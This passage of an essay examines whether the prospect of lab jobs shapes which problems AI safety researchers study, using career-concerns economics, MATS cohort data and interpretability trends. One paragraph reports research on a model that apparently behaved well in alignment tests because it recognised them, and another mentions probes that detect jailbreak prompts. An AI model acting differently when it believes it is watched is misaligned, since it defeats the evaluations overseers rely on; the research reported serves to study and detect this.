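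Theoretical computer science already has this problem with finished papers. The programme committee of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding them. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list shows 1,665. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 to 20,000 to 60,000 in two years.

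For STOC 2027, the committee limited each author to five submissions, required authors to put their names on their papers and made every submission public. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. They must also send a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them appears and explains the work. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, however, and they still assess mainly the paper. The committee calls all these rules experiments.

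Much like the research discussion in Anthropic's selection process, the video is a way to check whether a person understands the work published under her name. Safety experiments differ from proofs, but AI can now write their code and prose too. If hiring managers come to trust papers less, they will probably rely more on interviews and references.

Giving references more weight than papers would hurt people without connections. Anyone with a laptop can record a talk, but a calibrated reference requires a trusted researcher to have worked with the candidate for months. A strong paper used to be one of the few things a self-taught researcher far from Berkeley or London could send to a stranger. For someone like Ruta, who did get a place, the change would make her mentor's opinion worth more than her paper, and he objected when she named his lab in the abstract.

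## When does the prospect of a job change which project a researcher chooses?

Ruta knows that a lab will use her project, among other things, to estimate her ability. Economists call the resulting incentive "career concerns". Bengt Holmström first set out the standard model in 1982 and published the best-known version as *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). The model explains why someone on a fixed stipend might work very hard with no bonus on offer. Adding a hiring bar to it shows who would also change projects to get a job, and how much they would give up to do so.

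### How an employer's estimate moves

In Holmström's model,

output = ability + effort + noise.

Nobody, including the worker, knows her ability. The employer sees her output but not her effort. Her output also depends on noise, which covers luck and anything else that makes output a misleading guide to ability, such as a reader who can't tell whether a proof is important. Employers compete to hire her, so her next wage depends on how able they expect her to be.

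Before seeing any output, the employer has a best guess about her ability, called the prior mean. It also has a fair idea of how hard people in her position work. It subtracts that expected effort from her output and moves its guess part of the way toward what is left:

new estimate = prior mean + λ × (output − expected effort − prior mean)

λ = σ²(ability) / (σ²(ability) + σ²(noise))

Here σ² is the variance, a measure of spread. The weight λ is close to 1 when the employer knows little about her and can easily judge her output. It is close to 0 when the employer already knows her well or has trouble judging her output.

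One more unit of effort raises her output by one unit and the employer's estimate by λ units, so she works harder when λ is larger. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, write the condition for her effort *a* as ψ′(*a*) = δλ, where ψ′(*a*) is the disutility of the last unit of effort and δ is the weight she gives to future pay. If δ is 1 and the total disutility of effort is *a*²/2, her effort equals λ.

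The employer expects applicants to make this effort and allows for it when judging their ability. Acemoglu (2024) notes in the lecture slides *Career Concerns and Multitasking* that economists also call these "signal jamming" models. Ruta, for example, spent nine days polishing her code. If every applicant's code is polished, interviewers discount the polish and she gains nothing from it on average. But she can't stop, because they would take untidy code as a sign of lower ability.

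Holmström's 1999 article contained some mathematical errors, which Heinsalu (2018) fixed in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* without changing the results qualitatively.

Newcomers to AI safety fit the assumptions fairly well. They have short track records, their stipends don't rise with the quality of their work, and many seem unsure of their own ability, as the MATS fellows surveyed in 2024 were. The assumption that effort is hidden fits less well, because a mentor sees some of it.

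### Why a hiring bar matters

A larger λ makes a researcher work harder on a given project, but doesn't by itself give her a reason to switch projects. A legible project moves the employer's estimate a lot, but is as likely to lower it as to raise it. On average, the new estimate equals the old one whichever project she picks. If her pay rose linearly with the estimate, her expected pay would be the same for either project.

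In *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, Lukyanov (2025) models an expert choosing between a risky option and a safe one that reveals nothing about them. The paper proves that career concerns alone don't make the expert cautious if successes and failures are equally visible. The expert wants to be tested if they have more to gain from a rise in reputation than to lose from an equal fall, but not if they have more to lose.

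An applicant's payoff is far from linear in the lab's estimate of her ability, since she gets nothing if she just misses the bar. In an illustration with invented numbers, a researcher's ability has variance 1. She can choose a legible project whose noise has variance 0.5, which gives λ = 1/1.5 = 0.67, or an obscure one whose noise has variance 4, which gives λ = 1/5 = 0.2. The lab hires her if its new estimate of her ability is above the bar.

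Dewatripont and colleagues show that when ability follows a bell curve, the variance of the employer's new estimate is λ times the variance of ability. The estimate's standard deviation is therefore √0.67 = 0.82 for the legible project and √0.2 = 0.45 for the obscure one. If the bar is one unit above her prior mean, the estimate must rise by 1.22 standard deviations on the legible project, which happens about 11% of the time, and by 2.24 on the obscure project, which happens about 1.3% of the time.

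Suppose she values the job at 10 units, on the same scale she uses to value the research. The legible project gives her an expected 1.1 units from the job, and the obscure one gives her 0.13. She will choose the obscure project only if she thinks its research is worth about one unit more than the legible project's.

| Hiring bar, relative to her prior mean | Chance with legible project | Chance with obscure project | Extra value the obscure project needs |
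|---|---|---|---|
| 2 above | 0.7% | almost 0 | 0.07 |
| 1 above | 11% | 1.3% | 1.0 |
| 0.6 above | 23% | 9% | 1.4 |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 below | 89% | 98.7% | −1.0 |

The prospect of a job encourages researchers to choose legible work if the lab wouldn't hire them on its present estimate, which is the case for most unknown researchers. It has the opposite effect on those the lab would already hire, because the project could change the lab's mind. An established researcher who takes the legible project has an 11% chance of causing the lab to decide against hiring her, compared with 1.3% if she takes the obscure one.

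In practice the reversal is probably much weaker than the pull. The table uses the same variance for everyone, but a lab knows far more about an established researcher. If the variance of her ability were 0.2 instead of 1, and she were still one unit above the bar, her chance would be over 99.9% with either project, so she could choose between them on the merits. Similarly, *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) models fund managers, where those with good reputations can invest in gathering their own information while those with poor reputations copy others.

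The prospect of a lab job affects project choice most for people a little below the hiring bar, and hardly at all for those far below it. A researcher might have a one in 27 chance of being hired even with the legible project, which is roughly the ratio of hires to hopefuls estimated earlier for MATS applicants. She would give up about 0.36 units of research value to do that project. That is a third of what someone one unit below the bar would give up, but because lab jobs are scarce, many more people are in her position.

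The size of the effect in AI safety depends on numbers nobody has measured. If the legible project's noise were 2 instead of 0.5, the premium for someone one unit below the bar would fall from 1.0 to 0.3. Legible work may well be that noisy, since experienced raters at first agreed little about short empirical proposals. Nobody has tested agreement on theoretical proposals in the same way, so the difference in noise between the two kinds of work is a guess. The premium also rises in proportion to the value of the job, meaning how much better it is than the researcher's next-best option. For a fellow near the end of her stipend, that difference could be large.

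### Obscure work and risky work

A project can be easy to judge and still very likely to fail, so researchers who prefer easily judged work won't necessarily avoid risk. An unknown researcher might be drawn to a bold experiment if its result would be clear.

Some career concerns do discourage risk, though. In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025), advisers recommend either a safe course, which produces no evidence about their ability, or a risky one, which does. Most advisers who recommend the risky course are confident in it. An adviser who is barely willing to recommend it is less confident than the others, but the market judges her by the group's record. She expects her reputation to suffer, so she recommends the safe course even when the risky one is worth trying. This can happen without a hiring bar. A fellow with a promising idea is in a similar position if she has more doubts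 than most people who pitch such ideas and the safe project would reveal little about her.

Failures can also go unpublished. Lukyanov compares a lab that shelves a null result with one that publishes it as a Registered Report, a format in which a journal accepts a study before anyone knows the results. In his model, an expert gets no career value from a result that isn't made public, so making failures more visible makes risky projects more attractive. He predicts the largest change among people with strong reputations. He describes how to test this but doesn't report a test.

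In AI safety, how much a failed project hurts a researcher's job prospects depends on whether the employer knows her work firsthand. A fellow whose project fails may have no paper to show for it, but her mentor knows what she tried and how well she did it. The failure may therefore hurt her chances only a little at her mentor's lab, but a good deal everywhere else.

### Choosing work that employers can see

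Programmers have long given away skilled work that employers can inspect. Lerner and Tirole (2000) argue in *The Simple Economics of Open Source* that career concerns explain much of this, using case studies of the web server Apache, the programming language Perl and the email program Sendmail. The incentive is stronger when the right audience can see the performance, when effort affects the performance more, and when the performance reveals more about talent.

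Open-source software does well on all of these. An outsider can see who wrote a piece of code, how hard the problem was and whether the solution was clever. The programmer also has no boss whose advice might explain the result. Lerner and Tirole describe open source as a "port of entry" for a system administrator at a small academic institution, a rare chance to show talent to employers and investors. Several Apache contributors later took jobs in Apache groups at companies such as IBM.

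The same incentive affects which tasks people choose. Lerner and Tirole expect programmers to favour operating systems and programming languages, because other programmers will look at them. They expect less enthusiasm for documentation, easy-to-use interfaces and technical support, which mainly help people who can't judge the code. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024), in *Career Concerns As Public Good*, found such a shift among programmers looking for jobs. By analogy, a safety researcher hoping to be hired would rather release a new benchmark than maintain someone else's.

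A project's popularity can also depend on expectations. People who want an audience join projects that they expect others to join, so the same project can flourish or die depending on what everyone expects. Lerner and Tirole compare this to academic fads, in which some fields are neglected for years while others with no greater intrinsic interest draw crowds. This would help answer the commenter's question about why so many outsiders work on problems the labs already cover. But Lerner and Tirole also see a benefit in fads, because people in a crowded field work hard when they know many others will check their work.

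The argument carries over to AI safety only if a lab can tell what each person contributed. It can if a researcher built a tool alone, but often can't if a paper has six authors and the mentor supplied the idea, as Ruta's mentor did. Fellowship papers are therefore weaker evidence of talent than open-source code, which gives labs another reason to ask the mentor.

Lerner and Tirole treat the wish for a job and the wish for peers' respect as a single "signaling incentive" because the two have mostly the same effects. The distinction is crucial for the audition claim, which concerns only the wish for a job. A professor who has no interest in leaving her university may pick a fashionable, visible problem because she likes being read. Her work would look just like an applicant's, even though the prospect of a job didn't influence her choice.

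### When only one of two tasks counts

Many people split their time between a paper for the employer and a harder question for the weekend, rather than picking one project as assumed so far. Acemoglu's slides cover the case where a worker has two tasks and the employer sees the results of only one. If work on one task makes work on the other harder, a stronger reward for the visible task reduces effort on the hidden one.

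As an invented example, suppose a researcher puts effort *a*₁ into a legible project and *a*₂ into her own question. She gains a career reward of β from each unit of *a*₁ and satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of *a*₂. The strain of the work subtracts *a*₁²/2 + *a*₂²/2 + *a*₁*a*₂/2 from these gains, where the last term is the added strain of doing both. With no career reward, she puts one unit into her own question and none into the legible project. When β is 1, she puts two-thirds of a unit into each. When β is 2, she puts two units into the legible project and drops her own question.

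The researcher works twice as hard in the last case as in the first, so anyone counting papers would think the incentive had worked very well. There would be no record of the work she didn't do on her own question, and she might have dropped that question without ever deciding it was unimportant.

The result depends on Ruta's two tasks competing for her time or energy. If the skills from one task help with the other, as may be true of some theory and experiments, a stronger reward for the legible project could increase work on both. That probably doesn't apply to Ruta's two questions, since better Python wouldn't help her much with a theorem about self-modifying systems. The result also depends on the employer being unable to see the second task or unwilling to credit it. This is true if the question never leaves her notes, but less so if she brings it to her mentor every week.

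In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, Dewatripont and colleagues apply the theory of career concerns to officials in government agencies. They find that specialisation strengthens an official's incentives and that pursuing several missions weakens them, especially when outsiders aren't sure which missions the agency is pursuing. A researcher who wants a lab job would do better to stick to one topic for a similar reason. If she has one paper on interpretability, another on AI governance and a half-finished proof, a lab can't tell whether a weak paper reflects low ability or a month spent on something else.

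This needn't reduce research diversity, because even a field entirely of specialists can cover everything if they specialise in different things. The field narrows only if they all pick specialities that the same few employers can judge.

Better measurement can make things worse. Nikolova (2004), in *Career Concerns and Asymmetric Missions*, also studies a career-concerns model with two tasks and finds that more precise information can distort a worker's choices and hurt the employer. For example, a new benchmark that makes monitoring research easy to score would raise λ only for monitoring. Labs could then get more monitoring papers than they want.

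### Copying others to protect a reputation

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, describe a different reason to follow the crowd, which is worry about one's standing in the labour market. In their model, managers sometimes ignore what they know and copy other managers' investments. This is bad for society but can be rational for a manager with that worry.

Scharfstein and Stein's (1990) explanation of why managers copy each other, in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, relied on good managers making similar mistakes. If able people tend to see the same evidence, a manager who is wrong alone looks more foolish than one who is wrong along with everyone else, who may just have been unlucky. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper with the same title, showed that copying usually arises even without shared mistakes.

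An example with invented numbers illustrates the point. People initially think a research agenda has a 60% chance of being promising. Each researcher then forms a private impression, which is right 70% of the time. Alice's impression is good and she publicly joins the agenda, which raises everyone's estimate to 78%. Bo's impression is bad, which cancels out Alice's good one and brings Bo's own estimate back to 60%.

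An employer who judges forecasts gives the same credit for being right either way, whatever is at stake. If Bo wants to look like someone with good judgment, she should therefore back whatever is more likely to turn out right, so she joins the agenda, which has a 60% chance of being promising. But if joining would add 1 unit of progress when the agenda is promising and set progress back by 2 when it isn't, her joining is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 on average, and she should have stayed out. Carol, who chooses next, can't learn anything from Bo's choice, since Bo would have joined whatever her own impression was. The agenda can then seem to have a growing list of independent endorsements when it has only Alice's.

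Parts of this model fit AI safety well. Researchers announce their projects publicly and can see what respected people chose before them. But the employer in the model eventually learns who was right, while AI safety employers usually hire long before that. Nobody will know by the end of Ruta's fellowship whether cheap monitors can control much more capable systems, so a lab might instead judge her by whether she agrees with its own researchers. That could make copying more tempting, though the model doesn't cover this case.

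Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if researchers know exactly how good they are, and their impressions are independent, they don't all copy the person before them. The able ones act on what they see, and some of the less able ones contradict that person to look able. An unusual research agenda can therefore also be an audition. Newcomers who doubt their ability are more likely to copy, but they should copy less after a few years of feedback.

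Copying also depends on one researcher's choice being informative about another's. If two researchers work on unrelated problems, and able researchers' impressions aren't linked in some other way, neither has a reason to copy the other. The model therefore applies better to a choice between methods for supervising AI systems than to a choice between working on supervision and working on model welfare.

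### When the pull disappears or does no harm

If the lab could judge the obscure project as well as the legible one, λ would be the same for both and the prospect of a job would give no reason to prefer either. A mentor who understands a fellow's theorem, watches her prove it and has the lab's trust can remove most of the noise in that lab's judgment. Such mentors may be rare, because they need both a theorist's knowledge and influence with the people who hire.

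A separate measure of ability, such as a reference, settles most hiring decisions but makes the choice of project matter more in the close ones. Dewatripont and colleagues show that people have less incentive to work to impress the market when it has information about their talent that their effort can't change. In the worked example, suppose a lab has a reference that is unrelated to the project and as informative as the legible project. The remaining variance of the researcher's ability falls to one-third, and λ for the legible project falls from 0.67 to 0.4. If the reference leaves her a full unit below the bar, the premium for the obscure project falls from 1.0 to 0.03. But if it leaves her only 0.3 below the bar, the premium is about 1.75, higher than anything in the table.

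In general, the less a researcher stands to gain from a possible job, the less it affects which project she chooses. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) models experts who choose between simple advice and more complex advice that risks exposing them as wrong. They prefer the complex advice when their future pay hardly depends on their reputation, which can happen with tenure or severance pay. Similarly, a safety researcher with five years of secure funding and no wish to move has far less to gain from work that makes her ability easy for a lab to judge than one whose fellowship ends in March.

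The case is more complicated if an outside employer such as METR would hire Ruta at close to a lab salary. She would then lose much less by missing out on the lab job. But METR also has to judge her work, and it may find the same experiments easy to evaluate. She could keep working on monitors to get hired by METR, and the prospect of a lab job would no longer be the reason for her choice.

The prospect of a job changes a researcher's choice only if it outweighs the difference in value she sees between two projects. If it adds one unit to the appeal of the project more likely to get her hired, she will still work on an obscure question she thinks is worth three units more. Researchers who switch see a difference of no more than one unit, so if they judge the projects correctly, the field loses at most one unit for each of them. If they undervalue neglected questions because few people discuss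 them, the loss could be much larger.

Holmström concluded that career motives can be beneficial or harmful, depending on how closely what a person gains from their reputation matches what others gain from the work. If the monitoring project was also the more useful of Ruta's two options, the hope of a job pushed her toward the better choice and made her work harder on it.

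## Has lab hiring narrowed the range of problems studied outside?

In the MATS cohort of winter 2023-24, 44% of fellows worked on interpretability, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and 17% on oversight and control. Another 8% worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and choose, and 3% on formal verification, which aims to prove that a system will stay within set limits. MATS cited these figures in its 2024 exchange with the reader who thought the hope of a lab job also influenced which topics fellows chose.

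MATS had some evidence that fellows' interest in their research came before any wish to join a lab. It said fellows generally liked the idea of working at a government safety institute or an evaluations organisation, but preferred to continue their current research. Someone who had chosen a topic only to get into a lab should care more about the employer than the topic. Interpretability researchers also had few alternatives to the labs. A Google DeepMind employee in the same discussion named Apollo and various academic groups as the main ones. But MATS's evidence was anecdotal, and a fellow who had spent months on a topic to impress a lab might also say she wanted to keep working on it.

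The reader's stronger argument was that a cohort's interests depend on how MATS picks people. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, MATS chooses mentors first, allocates places to each of them, and then selects fellows to the mentors' specifications. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had ten of the 63 places. If all ten of his fellows worked on interpretability, they accounted for over a third of the cohort's work on it. Another fellowship, ERA, was about to give two-thirds of its places to governance and technical governance.

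So a fellow who preferred agent foundations may have worked on something else because MATS had few places for it, rather than to get a job. The topic was also declining for a reason unrelated to lab hiring, since MIRI had shifted its focus to technical governance.

MATS estimated that its 60 or so fellows were joining a field of about 500 technical researchers, and worried that choosing too many mentors of one kind could steer the whole field by accident. It planned to make interpretability less dominant, support governance mentors and set up an advisory board on mentor selection. It had written to 25 governance and policy researchers about mentoring, and seven had expressed interest.

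The retrospective also contains a hint of career motives. At the end of the programme, over 60% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a successful safety career. MATS thought this cohort had focused more deliberately on publishable projects than the previous summer's, whose fellows had repeatedly changed direction or done work they couldn't publish. But PhD programmes and funders also read publication lists, so a fellow could choose a publishable project without having a lab job in mind.

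### What MATS fellows study now

MATS (2026) analyzed its admissions using application data from five cohorts. One part of the analysis, *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, sorts the empirical streams of summer 2026 by topic. A stream is a mentor or group of mentors with their own fellows.

| Topic | Share of fellows, winter 2023-24 | Empirical streams, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 8 of 34 |
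| Oversight and control | 17% | 13 of 34 |
| Evaluations | 18% | 11 of 34 |
| Agent foundations | 8% | not included |
| Formal verification | 3% | not included |

The columns count different things, and one stream may take a single fellow while another takes ten. One stream also counts under both interpretability and oversight, and Nanda's is missing because he runs his own selection. Even so, interpretability's share has clearly fallen. Of the 2024 fellows who worked on one of the three empirical topics, 56% worked on interpretability. In 2026, mentors put 41 people on their ranked lists for interpretability, 60 for evaluations and 59 for oversight and control. Adding ten people for Nanda's stream would raise interpretability's share to only about 30%.

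The three topics are now more evenly represented, but labs want work on all of them, so a cohort can become more diverse by this measure and still stay within the labs' interests. MATS also tells applicants that the audiences for its empirical projects include safety teams at frontier labs, governments, evaluation organisations and other machine-learning researchers. Fellows therefore have a reason to make their work easy for labs to understand, even if they don't want to join one.

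Redwood pioneered control research before labs took it up, so the field's growth is a poor example of labs leading outsiders. A study that measured lab influence by the overlap between lab and outside topics would get the direction of influence wrong in this case.

Many applicants in the 2026 data were flexible about topic. Of the 804 people who reached the final stage, 604 applied to an interpretability stream, 699 to an evaluations stream and 627 to an oversight or control stream. These totals mean that at least 70% of the 804 applied to two or more of the three kinds, although one stream counts as two kinds, which inflates this figure a little. These applicants could easily be drawn towards whichever topic a lab was hiring for, but they could equally be generalists or people who badly wanted any fellowship.

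Interest in theory hasn't disappeared. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 687 applicants (31%) who selected the theory track and 1,683 who selected the empirical track. People who selected theory received 36 of the 126 offers, but applicants could select several tracks, so some of the 36 may be doing experiments.

Choosing mentors remains the most direct way to control the mix of problems studied. MATS's *Summer 2025*, a page about that year's cohort, reports 115 applications from prospective mentors and 57 mentors taking part. With that many candidates, MATS could have run a noticeably different programme even if no applicant had changed their mind about what to study.

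### Did Anthropic make interpretability popular?

Dan Hendrycks blamed Anthropic's leaders and like-minded grantmakers for the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argued that a decade of effort had produced roughly no returns and that the field's track record should determine how much attention it gets. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for more of this research and predicting something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

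If Hendrycks is right about the returns on interpretability research, something other than results must have kept people in the field. Many interpretability researchers would dispute his assessment. Christopher Potts, a Stanford academic, wrote in August 2025 that the number of success stories was rising fast. Even if Anthropic's leaders did make interpretability fashionable, Hendrycks's criticism is about opinion and money, and he doesn't mention people hoping for jobs.

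Another explanation he suggests is taste. AI researchers tend to be mathematically inclined, and he thinks the promise of a complete, detailed account of how a model works appeals to them. The MATS data fit this quite well. Among applicants to interpretability streams, a maths score one standard deviation higher went with roughly triple the odds of a mentor ranking the applicant, holding the other scores fixed. No other attribute had as large an effect. For oversight and control, software engineering had the largest effect, but raised the odds by a factor of only about 1.6. These estimates rest on a few dozen successful applicants and measure mentors' preferences, which may differ from what applicants enjoy.

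Transformer reports that the demand for advisors pushed some academics who study language processing to embrace the topic. It quotes a joke from a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The joke doesn't mention lab jobs, but some of those students may have wanted one. A professor with no interest in leaving her university could then change her research because her students hope to be hired. A study that asked professors only about their own career plans would miss this indirect audition effect.

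Outsiders also helped set the field's agenda. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) had contributors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a larger number from Apollo, MIT, Harvard and other outside organisations. Both lead authors listed Apollo as their affiliation. At least one contributor joined Anthropic after doing the work, and Chughtai was about to join a lab's safety team that year. Such people complicate the argument that lab hiring narrows outside research, because they influenced which problems the field considers important before the labs hired them. An outsider who picks a problem from the paper's list may be following a lab, or following other outsiders whom the labs happen to admire.

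### When Google DeepMind pulled back

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are small extra networks that represent a model's internal activity using only a few active units at a time. Researchers hoped each unit would correspond to a concept people could recognise.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who belong to that team, examined whether this helped with a practical task, spotting prompts from users who intend harm. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on about 3,900 others, some containing jailbreaks the detectors hadn't seen. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied directly to the model's internal activity, was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder unit couldn't fit the training prompts. One with about 20 units could, but did distinctly worse than the linear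 probe on the new ones. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap.

In March 2025 the team announced that it was deprioritising fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It said its own result wouldn't have been enough to change course, but several parallel projects had also found negative results, including the one described in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that those results had become substantially more negative since an earlier write-up.

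The lab was therefore responding partly to work done elsewhere, although two of the Kantamneni paper's five authors, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, were on the Google DeepMind team.

At the end of November, the team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now favoured problems where researchers can soon check whether a method works. The team's main example comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving in alignment tests. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the model recognised the tests, so they subtracted from its internal activity a pattern associated with being tested, and the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They had found that pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The technique broadly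 resembles the approach Hendrycks had recommended, which looks for patterns across many neurons.

The team openly asked researchers in industry and academia to join it. Nanda (2025) made the case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* at an event run by the nonprofit FAR.AI.

Some outsiders took up the new label quickly. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a map of the field by research agenda, already has an entry for pragmatic interpretability. MATS now describes Nanda's own stream in those terms, so his fellows will presumably work that way whatever jobs they want. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical forum post, says this view has become more common lately. But a label can spread faster than people change projects, and one critic's impression is weak evidence that they have changed them. A monthly count of outside papers on sparse autoencoders would better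 measure how fast people left that topic, but there doesn't seem to be one.

Others stayed in the field, and *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) defended it five months after the first retreat. Potts wrote the paper for a meeting on the field's next five years, which Anthropic organised with Goodfire, an interpretability company. The retreat also cannot explain why MATS has fewer interpretability streams, because MATS had already announced that plan in 2024.

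In March 2025 Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, and in April Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for more interpretability research. This disagreement between labs is more informative than Google DeepMind's retreat alone, which changed both the job prospects and the evidence. A researcher hoping to join Google DeepMind then had a career reason to drop sparse autoencoders, while one hoping to join Anthropic had much less reason to. The published results should have moved both in the same direction. If the two groups' research choices diverged over the following year, even after allowing for their different prior opinions of the research, that would be fairly good evidence of an audition effect.

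### Counting papers across the whole of AI

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020), the best-known attempt to measure narrowing, predates the current labs' dominance. It picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020. Software that groups words by how often they appear in the same abstracts then produced more than 550 usable topics.

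They measured diversity in three ways. The simplest is how evenly research is spread over topics. Another, the Rao-Stirling index, also accounts for how different the topics are. For each pair of topics, it multiplies the two topics' shares by the distance between them, and adds up the results. If a field has two topics at distance 1 and splits evenly between them, the index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. If 90% of the work goes to one topic, the index falls to 0.09. The third measure counts only the distances, so an unpopular topic contributes as much as a popular one.

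By the first two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Klinger and colleagues compared repeated random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015 and found that research involving companies was less diverse than the rest on all three measures. Companies did relatively more research on computer vision, language, advertising and hardware, and less on health and ethics. Papers with a company author received about twice as many citations as others, after adjusting for topic, year and the number of contributors.

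This is weaker evidence that industry narrowed research than it might seem. The 15 most active companies increased their share of AI papers during part of the period when diversity was growing. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon appeared to be among the narrowest institutions, along with Google and Microsoft, but the estimates for individual institutions are very uncertain. Those universities collaborate heavily with companies, which may have influenced them. They may also have specialised in deep learning because it worked. Klinger and colleagues say their analysis is descriptive and doesn't show that companies caused the change.

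Newer evidence is also mixed. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the percentage of industry-funded papers has fallen by 14% since 2020, while other AI researchers have engaged with them more. It also finds that citations in industry-funded papers are biased toward other industry-funded work by only 2%.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers, identified with the help of an AI model from 9,439 papers on generative AI. All came from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities. Anthropic, OpenAI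 and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the universities.

The differences were large on some topics. The universities produced 2.3 times as many generative AI papers as the companies, but 6.6 times as many on misinformation (53 against 8). If the prospect of lab jobs had led outside researchers to copy the labs, we would expect smaller differences. But most academics who study misinformation probably never thought of applying to an alignment team, so their choices are weak evidence about those who do.

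Topics that might embarrass the companies were rare in both company and university papers. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with the risks Strauss and colleagues considered most pressing once a model is in use, such as persuasion, medical errors and copyright violations. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords, which will have missed some papers. They blame commercial incentives and a philosophy focused on existential risk, which they say spread through the companies and eventually to universities. They also point out that outsiders can't see the companies' records of how people use their models. Even academics with no wish to work at a lab therefore can't study those records.

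Social media research has a comparable gap. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) finds industry ties in 49% of published papers. These ties are especially common in work on how users share misinformation and sparse in work on the dynamics of the platforms themselves, which is more likely to reveal harms from their design. Companies appear to be directing attention away from their own products, but funding and access to data could produce this pattern even if no researchers hoped for a job.

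### Narrowing without employers

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued that the field selects for tractable problems. His argument doesn't depend on anyone wanting a lab job. People who take on the hardest questions tend to get stuck, and then leave or switch to something easier. Newcomers join the researchers working on easier questions because those researchers have results to show.

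Losing researchers who don't get publishable results can change a field quickly, even if nobody changes topic to please an employer. In an invented example, 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. In the first round, 5 people on the hard problem and 30 on the easy one get a publishable result. Everyone else leaves, and each person who stays attracts one student to the same problem. There are now 10 people on the hard problem and 60 on the easy one, so the hard problem's share has fallen from 50% to 14%.

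Google DeepMind's change of direction shows that people who already have lab jobs respond to tractability too. The team said it was sceptical of long-term bets without clear milestones and wanted its work to be useful within about ten years. It usually prefers to wait for better models when today's allow only very limited tests of a problem. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to write such a plan before developing their theories.

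Tractability and the hope of a job usually favour the same quick, clear projects, but only tractability favours problems that are easy to study and that labs don't hire for. A keyword search for misinformation papers is one crude way to find such problems. If outside safety researchers avoid them even when they consider them important, Wentworth's argument can't explain it. The audition claim doesn't help explain why researchers leave hard theoretical questions if they do so at the same rate whether or not they want a lab job.

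### Following the people

Klinger and colleagues suggested following researchers who move from universities to companies, to see whether their topics change. A good test of the audition claim would follow people who haven't moved yet, beginning when they apply to a fellowship, before they meet a mentor. It would ask each applicant which question she would most like to work on, which for Ruta would have been her question about self-modifying systems. It would also ask how important she thinks the question is and how much she would like a job at each lab.

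The researchers would then wait for a lab to start or stop hiring on some topic for reasons unrelated to the research, such as a budget cut. They would compare how topic choices change among people who want lab jobs and among people who don't. For example, suppose 20% of each group works on monitoring before a lab opens many monitoring jobs. A year later, 35% of those who want lab jobs and 28% of the others work on it. The eight-point rise in the second group could come from new evidence, funding or fashion. The additional seven points in the first group would be the estimated audition effect.

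That estimate would be convincing only if the two groups had similar mentors and funders, and if their research topics had been changing in similar ways before the jobs appeared. People who want lab jobs may also pay more attention to lab research and be persuaded by it sooner. Asking them again how important they think the topic is would help a little, but the prospect of a job can change that opinion too. Someone who doesn't know the applicants' career plans should classify the projects, since many of them could loosely be called "monitoring".

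The study would also need almost 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 35% and 28%. One MATS cohort has only about 120 fellows, but the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026 might be enough if most of them agreed to take part, including those MATS turned down. MATS already holds application data, mentors' evaluations and alumni publications from several cohorts. However, it would be the wrong organisation to question applicants about lab jobs, because an applicant who hopes to work with an Anthropic mentor has an obvious reason to adjust her answer.

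## Is it a loss if outsiders work on problems the labs already recognise?

Even if lab hiring draws outsiders towards monitoring, evaluations and interpretability, that could be good for safety. The labs may have picked important problems, and more people working on them should solve them sooner. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for roughly fifteen years, thinks solving them sooner may do harm.

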